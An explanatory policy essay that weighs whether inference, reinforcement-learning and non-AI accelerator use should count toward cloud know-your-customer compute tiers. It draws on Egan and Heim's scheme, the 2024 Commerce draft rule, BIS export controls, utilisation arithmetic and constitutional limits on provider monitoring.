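# Whether inference and non-AI workloads should count toward cloud compute due diligence tiers

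## What a due diligence tier measures and what a cloud provider can see

Cloud computing means renting computers over a network. A company training a large AI model, or running one for millions of users, needs thousands of accelerators, which are chips designed to do very many calculations in parallel, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). The chips and the data centres that house them are expensive, so many developers rent them. In the most basic kind of rental, infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the provider supplies raw servers and the customer chooses the software.

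Since 2023, researchers and US officials have proposed that cloud providers find out more about their customers. The proposals are modeled on the know-your-customer (KYC) rule in banking, which requires a bank to establish who a client is and who owns it. Most of the proposals would set an amount of computing power ("compute") and require closer scrutiny of any customer who passes it. A due diligence tier is a level of checking that begins at such an amount. No general US law sets these tiers for cloud customers, and it remains open which uses of compute should count toward the amount. The same rented chips can be used to train a model, run a chatbot or forecast the weather.

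### Why the checks grow with volume

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, made an early and detailed case for tying the checks to compute volume. More training compute has typically meant a more capable model, so they expect dangerous abilities to appear first among the largest users. A high threshold would therefore cover few customers, and those few could afford to comply. As an indication of such customers' budgets, Egan and Heim cite an estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, cost $50 million. They use banking to show how expensive wide coverage can be, citing an estimate that financial institutions in the United States spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022.

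Volume is also easy to measure. Cloud companies charge for chips by the hour, so they know how much each customer uses without looking at anyone's code or data. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (2023), a comment to the US Commerce Department by the same two authors, relies on this point and argues that the volume of use can indicate the scale of an AI project and its potential risk. The provider cannot readily observe whether a customer is building or running a dangerous model, so volume serves as a proxy, though a poor one for a customer that simulates weather.

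A low tier might require only identifying information, such as a name, an address, a means of payment and perhaps an official document. The Commerce Department proposed something close to this in early 2024. Its draft rule, which the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarised in *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use*, would require US cloud infrastructure providers and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programmes. The duty would extend to all foreign customers, as *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) points out, so its threshold is in effect zero.

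At a high tier the provider would have to learn a good deal more. Egan and Heim drew up a list of possible duties, adapted from the bank rules:

- identify the directors and every beneficial owner, meaning anyone who exercises substantial control over the company or holds at least 25% of it, and check the answers against government registries;
- obtain a general account of what the customer wants the computing power for, and look into anyone to whom it sublets;
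- watch for use that departs from that account, such as a pattern typical of training from a customer that said it would only deploy a model;
- report customers who fit a profile that the government has defined as high risk, for example because the source of their money is unclear or because they request far more computing power than today's leading models took.

Egan and Heim attach all of these duties to a single threshold. In their comment to the Commerce Department, they add a lighter regime below it, in which providers would tell the Department every six months how much computing power they had contracted to each region. A scheme with several tiers would spread the same duties over more steps. Two of the duties already depend on the provider knowing something about what the customer is running, and Egan and Heim concede that providers will often find it hard to verify a customer's stated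 purpose.

### Four kinds of work on the same chips

Training is computation that changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine what the model produces from a given input. For example, a developer might train a language model by running it over trillions of words for several weeks and adjusting the weights after each batch. The definition also covers much smaller jobs. Heim and colleagues divide a model's life into design experiments, the main training run, "enhancement" (further refinement on a smaller dataset) and deployment, and weights change in the first three.

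Inference is computation that runs a model and leaves its weights alone, as when a chatbot answers a question.

Reinforcement learning uses inference as a step in training. A model generates outputs, called rollouts, which a program or another model scores. The training software then changes the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. For instance, a model might write sixteen solutions to a mathematics problem, which a checker marks before the weights are updated. The model writes these solutions only for training, but the chips do the same arithmetic as in inference, so someone who watched the hardware only during that step would see a model answering questions.

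The last kind of work has nothing to do with AI. Accelerators are good at doing simple calculations in parallel, which makes them useful for graphics and science. For example, a meteorological institute might rent GPUs to run a weather simulation, which has no model weights to change.

Ordinary cloud use on general-purpose processors, such as web hosting, is not part of the dispute. Heim and Egan limit their scheme to advanced AI chips and assume that most cloud activity never uses them.

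### Capacity, hours and operations

Banks measure a customer's activity in dollars. Regulators can measure a cloud customer's activity using at least three different quantities, and the same rental can look different depending on which one they choose.

Installed capacity is the amount of hardware that a customer can use at one moment. The simplest measure is the number of chips. US export law uses a finer one, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU launched in 2022, has a peak of about 989 trillion floating-point operations per second (teraFLOP/s) on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Aggregate TPP is the total for a group of chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026),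 a US rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips sets its threshold at an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000. That is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Capacity does not measure duration, so a customer that rents 760 chips for an afternoon has the same capacity as one that keeps them for a year.

Measuring use over time, in GPU-hours, fills that gap. One GPU-hour is one accelerator rented for one hour. A customer who rents 1,000 chips for ten hours and a customer who rents ten chips for 1,000 hours both use 10,000 GPU-hours, but only the first could have run a job that needs 1,000 chips at once.

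The third quantity is the total number of operations performed, measured in FLOP (FLOP/s measures speed). Training thresholds in law use FLOP. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, imposed reporting duties for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

A provider's billing records show capacity and hours. Heim and colleagues list the hardware a customer orders and the hours the customer uses it among the data that providers already collect, and they judge these figures highly difficult or impossible for a customer to falsify. Billing records don't show operations, so the provider has to derive them from GPU-hours or measure them on the machines.

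The derivation needs one assumption, the utilisation rate: the share of its peak speed that a chip sustains in practice. Suppose an H100 manages 40%. Then

989 × 10¹² FLOP per second × 0.40 × 3,600 seconds ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per GPU-hour,

and dividing 10²⁶ by that figure gives about 70 million GPU-hours. Ninety days have 2,160 hours, so a developer who wanted to finish in that time would need about 32,500 chips. At an illustrative price of $2 per GPU-hour the run would cost $140 million, which explains why so few customers come near such a threshold.

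The trouble is that the provider often does not know the 40%. The effect of other values is large:

| Utilisation | FLOP per H100-hour | GPU-hours for 10²⁶ FLOP | Chips for 90 days | FLOP behind a bill for 70 million GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.7 × 10¹⁸ | 140 million | 65,000 | 0.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 40% | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | 70 million | 32,500 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 60% | 2.1 × 10¹⁸ | 47 million | 21,700 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |

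The same bill can therefore correspond to compute well below the legal threshold or well above it, so published conversions need care. Heim and colleagues estimate that 10²⁶ operations would require around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation. But with a peak of 989 teraFLOP/s per chip, about 38,000 would be enough. Their figure is correct only if the peak is closer to 630 teraFLOP/s.

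Utilisation varies for reasons that don't appear on an invoice. Chips wait for data from other chips, machines fail, and a customer may reserve servers and leave them idle. Utilisation also depends on the workload. Heim and colleagues expect accelerators to run at a fairly constant rate in training and at a variable one in inference, where demand rises and falls with user activity. An estimate of operations that assumes the utilisation of a training run will therefore be wrong for a fleet that serves a chatbot.

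Even the peak speed depends on the number format a job uses. The H100 does about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. On the 64-bit numbers common in scientific simulation, it reaches at most 67 teraFLOP/s, less than a tenth of the 16-bit rate. To convert GPU-hours into FLOP accurately, a provider must therefore know roughly what the customer is running, but volume was supposed to be a proxy for that information.

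A regulator can avoid guessing utilisation by assuming it is full. Performing 10²⁶ operations on 16-bit numbers takes at least about 28 million H100-hours, so a customer who has used fewer has certainly not reached the threshold at that precision. But the rule then also catches customers who have performed far fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

A second gap between a bill and a legal threshold is that the order's threshold applied to one model, whereas a tier applies to a customer, who may run hundreds of jobs. Heim and colleagues treat the customer's total as an upper bound on any job within it. If the total is under 10²⁶, so is every job. If it is over, the provider knows only that one very large run was possible, because the same chips could have trained many small models or served a finished one. Heim and colleagues also want providers to estimate computing speed, since a developer could train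 one model in stages at several companies and keep the total at each under the threshold. The total also depends on the period it covers and on whether affiliated companies count as one customer.

### What the provider sees under each type of service

How much a provider knows beyond the bill depends on the service it sells. If it runs its own software beneath the customer's on the servers it rents out, it can record how busy each accelerator is and how fast data moves through the chip's memory. Those readings are difficult to get on "bare metal" servers, where the customer controls all the software. The provider still controls the network and electricity supply, so it can log the power the machines draw and the traffic between them. In six interviews between October 2023 and February 2024, cloud companies told Heim and colleagues that providers often already collect this kind of technical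 data to tune their services.

In either case, cloud services are designed so that providers normally cannot inspect a customer's code or data. Providers also have no working method for observing whether a program is rewriting model weights in memory, which would be the most direct sign of training. They must therefore infer what a job is doing from indirect signals, and researchers have had good results with such inference mostly under laboratory conditions.

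A provider can see more of the workload when it runs a managed training service. The customer hands over a program and points to the data, and the provider's own software starts the servers, runs the job and shuts them down. The provider knows that the customer submitted the work as training, when it began and ended, and how many chips it occupied. The training label is weak evidence if the service accepts arbitrary programs, since a customer could submit a simulation as a training job. In a narrower kind of service, the customer uploads examples and selects a model to fine-tune, and the provider runs its own training code. The provider then knows the model's size and how many tokens (fragments of text, often a short word each) it processes. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter, or weight, for each token, so the provider can estimate FLOP without guessing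 utilisation.

The provider sees the most when it serves the model itself and customers send requests over the internet. It can read the requests as far as its privacy terms allow, and it usually charges by the token. Inference takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, so with a model of 100 billion parameters, a customer would have to buy about 500 trillion tokens to use 10²⁶ operations.

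That customer, however, rents no accelerator, and its bill lists no GPU-hours. Heim and colleagues exclude services that offer ready-made models from their definition of a compute provider. If a company offering such a model rents its chips from someone else, the GPU-hours used to answer millions of users' questions are all recorded on that company's account. A developer with its own data centres receives no invoice, and Heim and colleagues would extend the duties to this internal use so that nobody can avoid them by owning the hardware.

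A tier for customers who rent accelerators therefore has to be based mainly on chips and hours, plus whatever the provider can infer or the customer declares. Three possible counts differ in what moves a customer up a tier. A training-only count includes only computation used to train models. A total count includes all accelerator use or capacity, whatever the customer runs. Under a two-step count, the provider asks customers with a high enough total volume what the computation is for, and their answer decides the final tier.

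## The case for counting only training

The argument for counting only training is that if the checks are meant to show a government who is building the most capable AI models, they should cover the training runs that produce those models. A model acquires its abilities during training, as its weights change. Running the finished model may do harm on a large scale, but a government that had checked the training run would already know who built it.

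Training at this level is also rare and hard to spread out. A run of 10²⁶ operations occupies tens of thousands of chips for months, and developers want those chips in one place, on a fast network. Few companies can order that much compute, and few providers can supply it. A finished model is much easier to move. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes, which fits on one server with eight H100s. Its owner could run copies at dozens of providers and stay far below any plausible tier at each. A provider that learns of a worrying training run while it is under way can suspend the customer before the model is finished, but cutting off one account afterwards achieves little because the owner can run the model elsewhere.

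Governments have already set thresholds based on the computation used to train a model. Executive Order 14110 set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, as did the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which controlled exports of advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced models. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes the rule's aim as preserving US technological leadership while keeping such models from malicious actors. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. These laws don't all count the same computation as training, but a due diligence tier based on training could borrow their thresholds. Cloud providers would then look for the same event as regulators.

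Counting only training also spares ordinary customers stricter due diligence. A company with a popular chatbot, a film studio that renders animations and a weather institute could rent as many chips as they liked without moving up a tier.

### Egan and Heim's scheme

Egan and Heim want their KYC scheme to identify the organisations at the forefront of AI development, by which they mean those that use the most training compute. The US government could then discuss risks with particular companies, check whether they were keeping the voluntary safety commitments that leading developers made in 2023, and learn early of a sudden advance. The scheme would also support narrower export controls. Egan and Heim would stop companies on the Entity List, a US list of foreign parties that exporters may not supply without a licence, from renting computing power above the threshold, but would not extend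 the ban to every customer in China.

Egan and Heim accept that the scheme will miss some dangerous models, including certain models that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons but needed little compute to train. They think a threshold low enough to catch these models would burden industry and give the government more information than it could use, so they leave such models to other safeguards.

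Egan and Heim suggest starting with a threshold equal to the number of operations used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, a 2023 model from Anthropic. Only a handful of models would have qualified. Two months later, in their comment to the Commerce Department, they supported the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in Executive Order 14110, arguing that it excluded existing models and would capture the next generation. They expected the government to keep revising the figure. The compute behind leading models was doubling every six to twelve months, which means the largest training runs would grow between eightfold and 64-fold in three years. A fixed threshold that at first covered only the leading models would soon cover many less advanced ones. Egan and Heim would lower the threshold if better algorithms let developers reach the same capabilities with fewer operations, and raise it if society became better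 at handling the risks.

One practical difficulty is that a provider learns a customer's total compute use only as it accumulates. Egan and Heim therefore suggest warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. For a 90-day run that ends exactly at the threshold, the warnings would come on days 45 and 72. If the provider had not completed its checks when the customer reached 100%, it would have to end the customer's access. Egan and Heim doubt that this would happen often, because a customer who needs thousands of scarce chips has to negotiate with a sales team well in advance. They also expect most customers to be far below the threshold, a few to be far above it and hardly any to be near it.

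They infer this gap from the cost of frontier models and the small number of companies that build them, not from customers' usage records. The inference is reasonable for training, where a developer either decides on a very large run or does not. It is weaker for inference workloads, since a chatbot's traffic can grow month by month past any threshold. Counting only training would therefore also leave providers with fewer borderline customers, which is another point in its favour.

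But the scheme would count all of a customer's computing, even though its purpose is mostly about training. Egan and Heim put large-scale inference outside the scope of their paper and mention its oversight as a possible later policy. Yet they would have providers calculate a customer's total operations from the chip-hours on its bill, which accumulate whether the chips are training a model or answering questions. They acknowledge part of the problem in a footnote, noting that total compute could be two to four times what the training itself needed because developers experiment and refine. On that estimate, a customer whose bill corresponds to 10²⁶ operations may have put only 2.5 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ into its final model. In their comment to the Commerce Department, they describe the scheme as a way to monitor "large-scale deployment" as well as frontier development.

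### The proposed rule of January 2024

The US government came closest to adopting a training trigger in early 2024. Executive Order 14110 had instructed the Secretary of Commerce to propose requiring US cloud providers to tell the government when a foreign customer used their services to train a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. Until the Secretary chose other criteria, the requirement would cover any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The order relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president regulate foreign transactions during a declared national emergency.

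The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls within the Commerce Department, published the draft *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* on 29 January 2024. The draft combined two duties with different origins, and how the customer uses the chips matters only to the second.

The older duty, to run an identification programme for all foreign customers, comes from an executive order on foreign hackers who rent American servers, which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021. According to Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers*, providers would have to certify their programmes to BIS every year and would be responsible for their foreign resellers' compliance. BIS could exempt a provider or reseller that followed good security practice. This duty applies at any volume, so it would not require anyone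 to count compute.

The newer duty covered only training. A provider would have to report any transaction by or for a foreign person that "results or could result in" the training of a large AI model with potential uses in malicious cyber activity. Ankura's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Proposed Rule Impacting AI* adds that a later change to an arrangement could also trigger a report, for instance if a customer who had rented servers for another purpose expanded the contract to train such a model. The draft defined a large AI model by its technical characteristics, not by the size of the customer's bill. It referred to the conditions for a "dual-use foundation model", the executive order's term for a powerful general-purpose model that could threaten security, and to other "technical parameters of concern".

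A provider also did not have to be certain that a customer was training such a model. Gibson Dunn's *US Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* (2024) explains that the duty depended on "knowledge", which the draft defined to include actual knowledge and awareness of a high probability. BIS could infer such awareness if a provider had deliberately avoided finding out.

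Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* describes the Department's own example, in which a foreign corporation proposes to train a large AI model on a US provider's infrastructure and signs an agreement to do so. This case is easy because the provider has the customer's purpose in writing. Suppose instead that a foreign company orders 32,500 networked H100s for three months and gives no reason. The provider has no actual knowledge of a training run, but a run above 10²⁶ operations is one of the few uses that make sense for such an order, and a provider that chose not to ask would risk an accusation of wilful blindness. If the company said it would use the chips to serve an existing model, and the technical signals did not contradict this, the provider would probably have nothing to report.

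The words "could result" make the duty harder to interpret. The duty might apply only when the provider knows that the customer is likely to train a large model, or whenever it knows that the rented chips are sufficient to train one. The broader reading would turn the training trigger into a capacity threshold, since any sufficiently large rental could result in a large model, whatever the customer intended. Kelley Drye expected providers to need procedures for identifying reportable transactions, and a cautious provider would probably have based them on the size of the order.

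The Department of Commerce (2024) accepted comments until 29 April 2024 but had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, so nobody had to settle the point. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy from 18 March 2025. The revocation removed the instruction behind the training reports, but the identification duty rests on the 2021 order. The Department could in principle complete that half alone, though it is unclear whether it intends to.

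### Training as a warning sign in export controls

After the revocation, BIS continued to single out training, but only for customers that are companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China ("restricted companies").

In its policy statement of 13 May 2025, BIS (2025) found that access to advanced chips for training AI models could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in those countries. The statement had to approach cloud computing indirectly. As WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recounts, BIS had previously advised that selling computing capacity was not subject to its export regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS could still regulate the chips on their way to the data centre and the conduct of Americans who helped, and the statement warned three kinds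 of actor:

- Exporters. Supplying chips to a cloud provider anywhere in the world that will use them to train models for restricted companies is a red flag, a sign of possible prohibited use that the exporter has to look into, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.
- US persons. They may need a licence for any support or service if they know that it will be used for, or may assist, the training of a model for a restricted company, as Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* explains.
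- Foreign companies. BIS may add a company to the Entity List for training models for restricted companies if the models could support those weapons or military-intelligence uses. Akin note that this can happen even if the company has broken no rule.

The statement is guidance, not a regulation, but it has legal effect because many export controls depend on what the exporter knew. An exporter who has been warned that training for restricted companies is suspect will find it harder to plead ignorance. Mondaq's *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused* concludes that the guidance can trigger a licence requirement for items that would not otherwise need a licence.

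On the same day, BIS advised exporters on how to recognise a risky data centre, using a measure of size. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance* reports that BIS recommended additional review of any data centre able to power more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips, since it might have enough of those chips to train models for countries of concern. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, 10 megawatts supports roughly 7,000 H100s, which would take about 14 months to perform 10²⁶ operations at 40% utilisation. An exporter can find out a building's power supply far more easily than what its tenants will run, so BIS used the power supply as evidence of what they will run.

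The interim final rule of November 2026 moved further from training. It requires exporters to get a licence for chips destined for a data centre that gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. With a narrow exception, the requirement applies whether those companies use the capacity for training or inference. BIS cannot have chosen the figure to detect frontier training runs, because 12 million TPP of chips at 40% utilisation would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. Morrison Foerster report that the rule also rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, so US export law lost a threshold stated in training operations.

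It is unclear whether the rule also changed the standing of the May 2025 statement. Part of the statement now has a counterpart in binding law. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) cites the rule's preamble, which extends the licence requirement to a data centre whose customer is not a restricted company but trains models for one, takes part in such training or supplies models to one. The exporter must therefore have some idea of what its customer's customers are doing. The statement is broader than the rule in other respects. It sets no minimum capacity, and it warns US persons about supporting training, wherever the chips are. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the rule does not by its terms cover computing power rented from data centres inside the United States. If the statement remains in force, training for a restricted company could still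 create a legal risk below 12 million TPP and in American data centres.

### Establishing that a customer is training

All of these measures impose duties that begin with training, so someone has to establish that training is taking place. A provider of raw servers cannot see this directly. It can rely on what the customer says, infer the workload from technical signals, or use a proxy such as the volume of compute.

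Customers' own statements may be enough for part of the purpose, if that part is to give the government an organised view of what companies that openly train leading models are doing. These companies usually announce the results, and many have contracts with their cloud provider that describe the work. They have little reason to lie to a provider about a run they will publicise within months, so a declaration backed by penalties for false answers could work reasonably well.

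Anyone who wants to avoid attention can easily evade a training-only count. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, and some customers responded by splitting their deposits across accounts and days. Egan and Heim expect AI developers to try the same with large training projects. Splitting a training run is technically awkward, but under a training-only count, a developer could leave the run intact and call it inference. If all workloads counted, the developer would have no reason to mislabel it.

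A customer could stay below a training threshold by misreporting a fairly small share of its computing. Suppose it rents 40,000 H100s for 90 days, or 86.4 million GPU-hours, and uses all of them to train one model. At 40% utilisation, it performs about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. It could bring its declared training below 10²⁶ by reporting about a fifth of those hours as inference. Many large developers do both kinds of work on the same chips, so the provider would have no reason to be suspicious of that split. Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to distinguish from inference, because its rollouts look like inference.

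Some cloud companies sell "confidential computing", which uses hardware protections to make it technically impossible for the provider to see the customer's data. Egan and Heim suggest starting with facts the customer must disclose when ordering: the type of cluster, how its GPUs are networked and the number of chip-hours. These tend to differ between training and inference, and network traffic might reveal more. In 2023 they left the question of how well such signals separate the two to future research, and proposed using them only as grounds for asking the customer further questions.

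A restricted company could also benefit from the cloud without training anything there. Heim and Egan warn that Chinese customers might rent foreign computing power for many smaller tasks to free their own chips at home for training. A training-only count would miss these rentals, even though they would have made the training run possible. The regional reports that Heim and Egan propose could reveal them because the reports would cover every kind of work.

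These difficulties help explain why people who set out to regulate training so often end up measuring something else, such as billed hours or a building's power supply. Counting only training is still a coherent way to decide which customers deserve the closest scrutiny. But it can trigger that scrutiny only if the provider has already singled out a customer by some means other than knowing that the customer trains models.

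Egan and Heim mention two possible technical solutions, "proof of training" and "proof of inference", which would let a customer show what it used its compute for without revealing its code or data to the provider. The burden of proof would then shift to the customer, and the provider could deduct verified inference hours from the customer's total. When Egan and Heim wrote, proof of training was only a potential concept and proof of inference was unexplored. Without such methods, a provider that applies a training-only tier has to rely on compute volume to decide which customers to ask about their workloads.

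## The case for counting all accelerator use

If a provider has to start from volume anyway, a regulator could set the tier by volume alone, whatever the customer runs. A chatbot company, a developer in the middle of a training run and a weather institute would then face the same checks if they rented the same chips for the same time. The arguments for this approach are that providers already measure total use, customers can switch chips between kinds of work, counting total use doesn't expose their code or data, and running a finished model on a large scale may be dangerous in itself. Much of this case comes from Heim and Egan, although they treat total use only as a "first filter" for finding large customers.

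### Billing records

The provider's bills already show total accelerator use. Heim and Egan add that customers usually do not share an accelerator, so the provider can assign almost every chip-hour to a single account. A government could therefore introduce a total count without waiting for new hardware or monitoring software.

The alternatives to billing data are less mature. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 technical mechanisms for overseeing AI chips on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Billing records and similar data received the top rating. Counters built into the chip, which would record operations directly so that utilisation need not be estimated, were rated two levels lower. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop these counters, which would then take another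 four years to become widespread.

But a regulator who wants to use the bill still has to decide how to compare chips, because they do different amounts of computing in an hour. Nvidia's A100, the H100's predecessor, has a peak of 312 teraFLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, so 1,000 A100-hours represent about as much computing as 315 H100-hours. Analysts deal with this by choosing a reference chip. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, for example, states the compute that leading developers use for research, training and inference in H100-equivalents. A tier would need a similar conversion rate, which the regulator would have to update as new chips arrived.

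The period over which operations are counted matters more when the count covers all use than when it covers only training. A training run ends with a final total, but a popular service may run indefinitely and eventually exceed any fixed threshold. At full utilisation, 10²⁶ operations take 28 million H100-hours. A fleet of 13,000 H100s reaches that figure in 90 days, a fleet of 3,200 in a year and a fleet of 320 in ten years. Only the largest of these fleets resembles a frontier developer's. A regulator would therefore have to count use within a fixed window, such as the last 90 days, or measure installed capacity.

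Each provider's billing records also cover only its own services, and Ansari points out that nobody adds up a customer's use across providers. Heim and Egan suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies compare lists and learn only which names appear on both. A provider could then discover that a customer close to the threshold was also a large customer elsewhere, without seeing its competitor's other accounts. The method works less well when a customer spreads its work across many providers. A customer that buys a tenth of the threshold amount from each of ten providers is not close to the threshold at any of them, so no provider would have a reason to list it.

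### What a customer could do with the same chips

Training and inference both consist largely of multiplying big tables of numbers. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario of very rapid AI progress, notes that most of the computation in either can run in parallel, so both suit the same chips. A company can therefore switch its rented chips between training and inference without changing its order.

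Suppose a chatbot company rents 40,000 H100s and its traffic halves for eight hours every night. It can move the remaining conversations onto half of the servers, train a model on the other 20,000 chips and switch them back in the morning. This would give it 160,000 GPU-hours of training a night without changing its bill. At 40% utilisation, the company would pass the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations after about 44 nights and 10²⁶ after a little more than 14 months.

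After a large training run, a developer can also switch tens of thousands of chips from training the model to serving it. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Toby Ord (2025) cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that the chips needed to train a leading model can afterwards run "millions" of copies of it. If a provider counted only training, the customer's compute count would stop rising when the model began to affect the outside world.

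A provider that measures capacity can also assess a customer before any work starts. When a customer signs a contract for 40,000 networked chips, the provider knows that the customer could begin a very large training run, whereas a count of training operations stays at zero until the run starts. Heim and Egan regard the ability to restrict or shut off access at any time as an advantage of controlling rented chips rather than exported ones. A provider can use that ability better if it checked the customer at the start.

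However, the chips are not fully interchangeable. A large training run needs fast connections among thousands of accelerators because the chips must combine their results after every batch. Heim and Egan explain that inference needs such connections only within the small group of chips that holds one copy of the model. A company might rent 40,000 accelerators across forty cities to answer questions close to its users, but they would be poorly suited to training one large model. Some accelerators are also designed mainly for inference. Slow connections are less of an obstacle for reinforcement learning, since scattered servers can generate rollouts, but the training software still has to update the weights somewhere.

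Simply totaling chips therefore overstates what some customers could do, and it also treats ability as evidence of intent. A film studio with 5,000 well-connected GPUs could train a language model, but hardly any film studio will. The argument from interchangeability is a good reason for a provider to check who controls so many chips, but a much weaker reason to treat every such customer as a frontier developer.

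### Two capacity counts in US law

Since 2023, US officials have twice used hardware capacity in AI rules in ways that resemble counting all accelerator use. Executive Order 14110 required reports on large computing clusters as well as large models. Ansari gives the test for clusters as more than 10²⁰ operations per second and networking of more than 100 gigabits per second. The order used the theoretical maximum speed, so nobody had to estimate utilisation. Reaching 10²⁰ operations per second takes about 101,000 H100s with 16-bit numbers or half as many with 8-bit numbers, and the order didn't say which format to use. At 40% utilisation, a cluster at the threshold could perform 10²⁶ operations in 29 days.

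An owner had to report such a cluster even if it was only serving a finished model. The networking condition nevertheless shows that the test was aimed at training. Servers that each answer separate questions exchange little data, so someone who cared only about inference would have no reason to require a fast network. The order also referred to capacity "for training AI". The test is therefore better described as a count of potential training than as a count of all accelerator use.

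The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 used a simpler measure. It required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions. According to a summary on Mondaq, one exception let exporters send up to 26.9 million TPP of chips (roughly 1,700 H100s) per calendar year to any one "ultimate consignee", the final recipient of the goods, in any number of shipments. The limit did not depend on how the chips were networked or whether they were used for training or inference.

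BIS presumably considered the figure too small to worry about, since the exception was for volumes that pose no significant risk to national security. At 40% utilisation, 1,700 H100s would take about four years and eight months to perform 10²⁶ operations. But the allowance renewed every year, so a recipient who used all of it could have about 5,000 H100s after three years. The rule counted the chips a company received each year, whereas a cloud provider would more naturally count the chips a customer has at a given time.

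The order was revoked in January 2025, and BIS announced that May that it would rescind the rule. Neither measure set due diligence tiers for cloud customers. The cluster test applied to the owner of the machines, and a cloud company could have reported a cluster's size and location without naming its customers. The volume exception applied to the recipient of the chips, so the calculation would have been the same whether a data centre that imported 1,700 H100s rented them all to one customer or divided them among 500.

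They do show that officials were willing to count hardware without asking about its use, as BIS later did in its rule on remote access. Ansari goes further and takes the order as proof that governments can administer reporting based on compute, but concedes that nobody has tested how accurate the reports would be if companies tried to evade them. Even the claim that governments can administer such reporting seems generous, given that the order was in force for less than fifteen months.

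### Reporting without inspecting

A provider can count a customer's total accelerator use with only the information it holds as a seller. Lu (2025) explains why this matters under the US Constitution in *Compute Monitoring*, a note in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*. She distinguishes reports of objective compute metrics, such as how much processing power a customer used and for how long, from rules that would make a provider open the customer's data or judge what a model could do.

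The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches, but it generally does not cover information they have voluntarily given to a business. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court applied this principle to the telephone numbers a caller dials. The phone company needs the numbers to do its job, and they are separate from the conversation. Lu expects courts to treat records of purchased compute and usage logs like dialled numbers, whereas encrypted training data would be more like the conversation.

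If the government required a provider to search, the provider might also count as a government agent, and its searches would then have to satisfy the Fourth Amendment. Several US appeals courts have held that an internet company that chooses to scan for images of child sexual abuse is not acting for the government, even though the law requires it to report whatever it finds. Lu thinks the answer might change if a law compelled cloud companies to examine training data that they now leave alone.

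The First Amendment also limits the government's power to compel speech. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can require a business to disclose facts if they are uncontroversial and the burden is not excessive. Lu expects a report of compute use to pass this test. She is more doubtful about the part of the Commerce Department's 2024 draft on models with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity, since the provider might have to decide which models have them. She thinks courts would probably strike down a law that required providers to write software to defeat their own encryption. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell confidential computing and let customers keep their own encryption keys, so in many cases they could not meet a duty to inspect without such software.

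These are predictions about questions the courts have not settled. Orin Kerr, a legal scholar whose work Lu discusses, has argued that encrypting data does not create a constitutional expectation of privacy. But the uncertainty is mostly about access to content, which is a reason to prefer a measure that does not inspect it.

It is less clear that the argument favours a total count over a training-only count. Lu also expects courts to accept a log of when a training run took place and how much compute it used. Providers can ask customers to declare their training, or measure the electricity their servers draw, without searching their files. Very detailed measurements could be a harder case. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court protected phone location records held by a phone company, partly because they reveal so much about a person's life. A training-only count raises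 serious constitutional problems only if providers have to look inside a job to confirm that it is training, which none of the proposals for customer checks requires.

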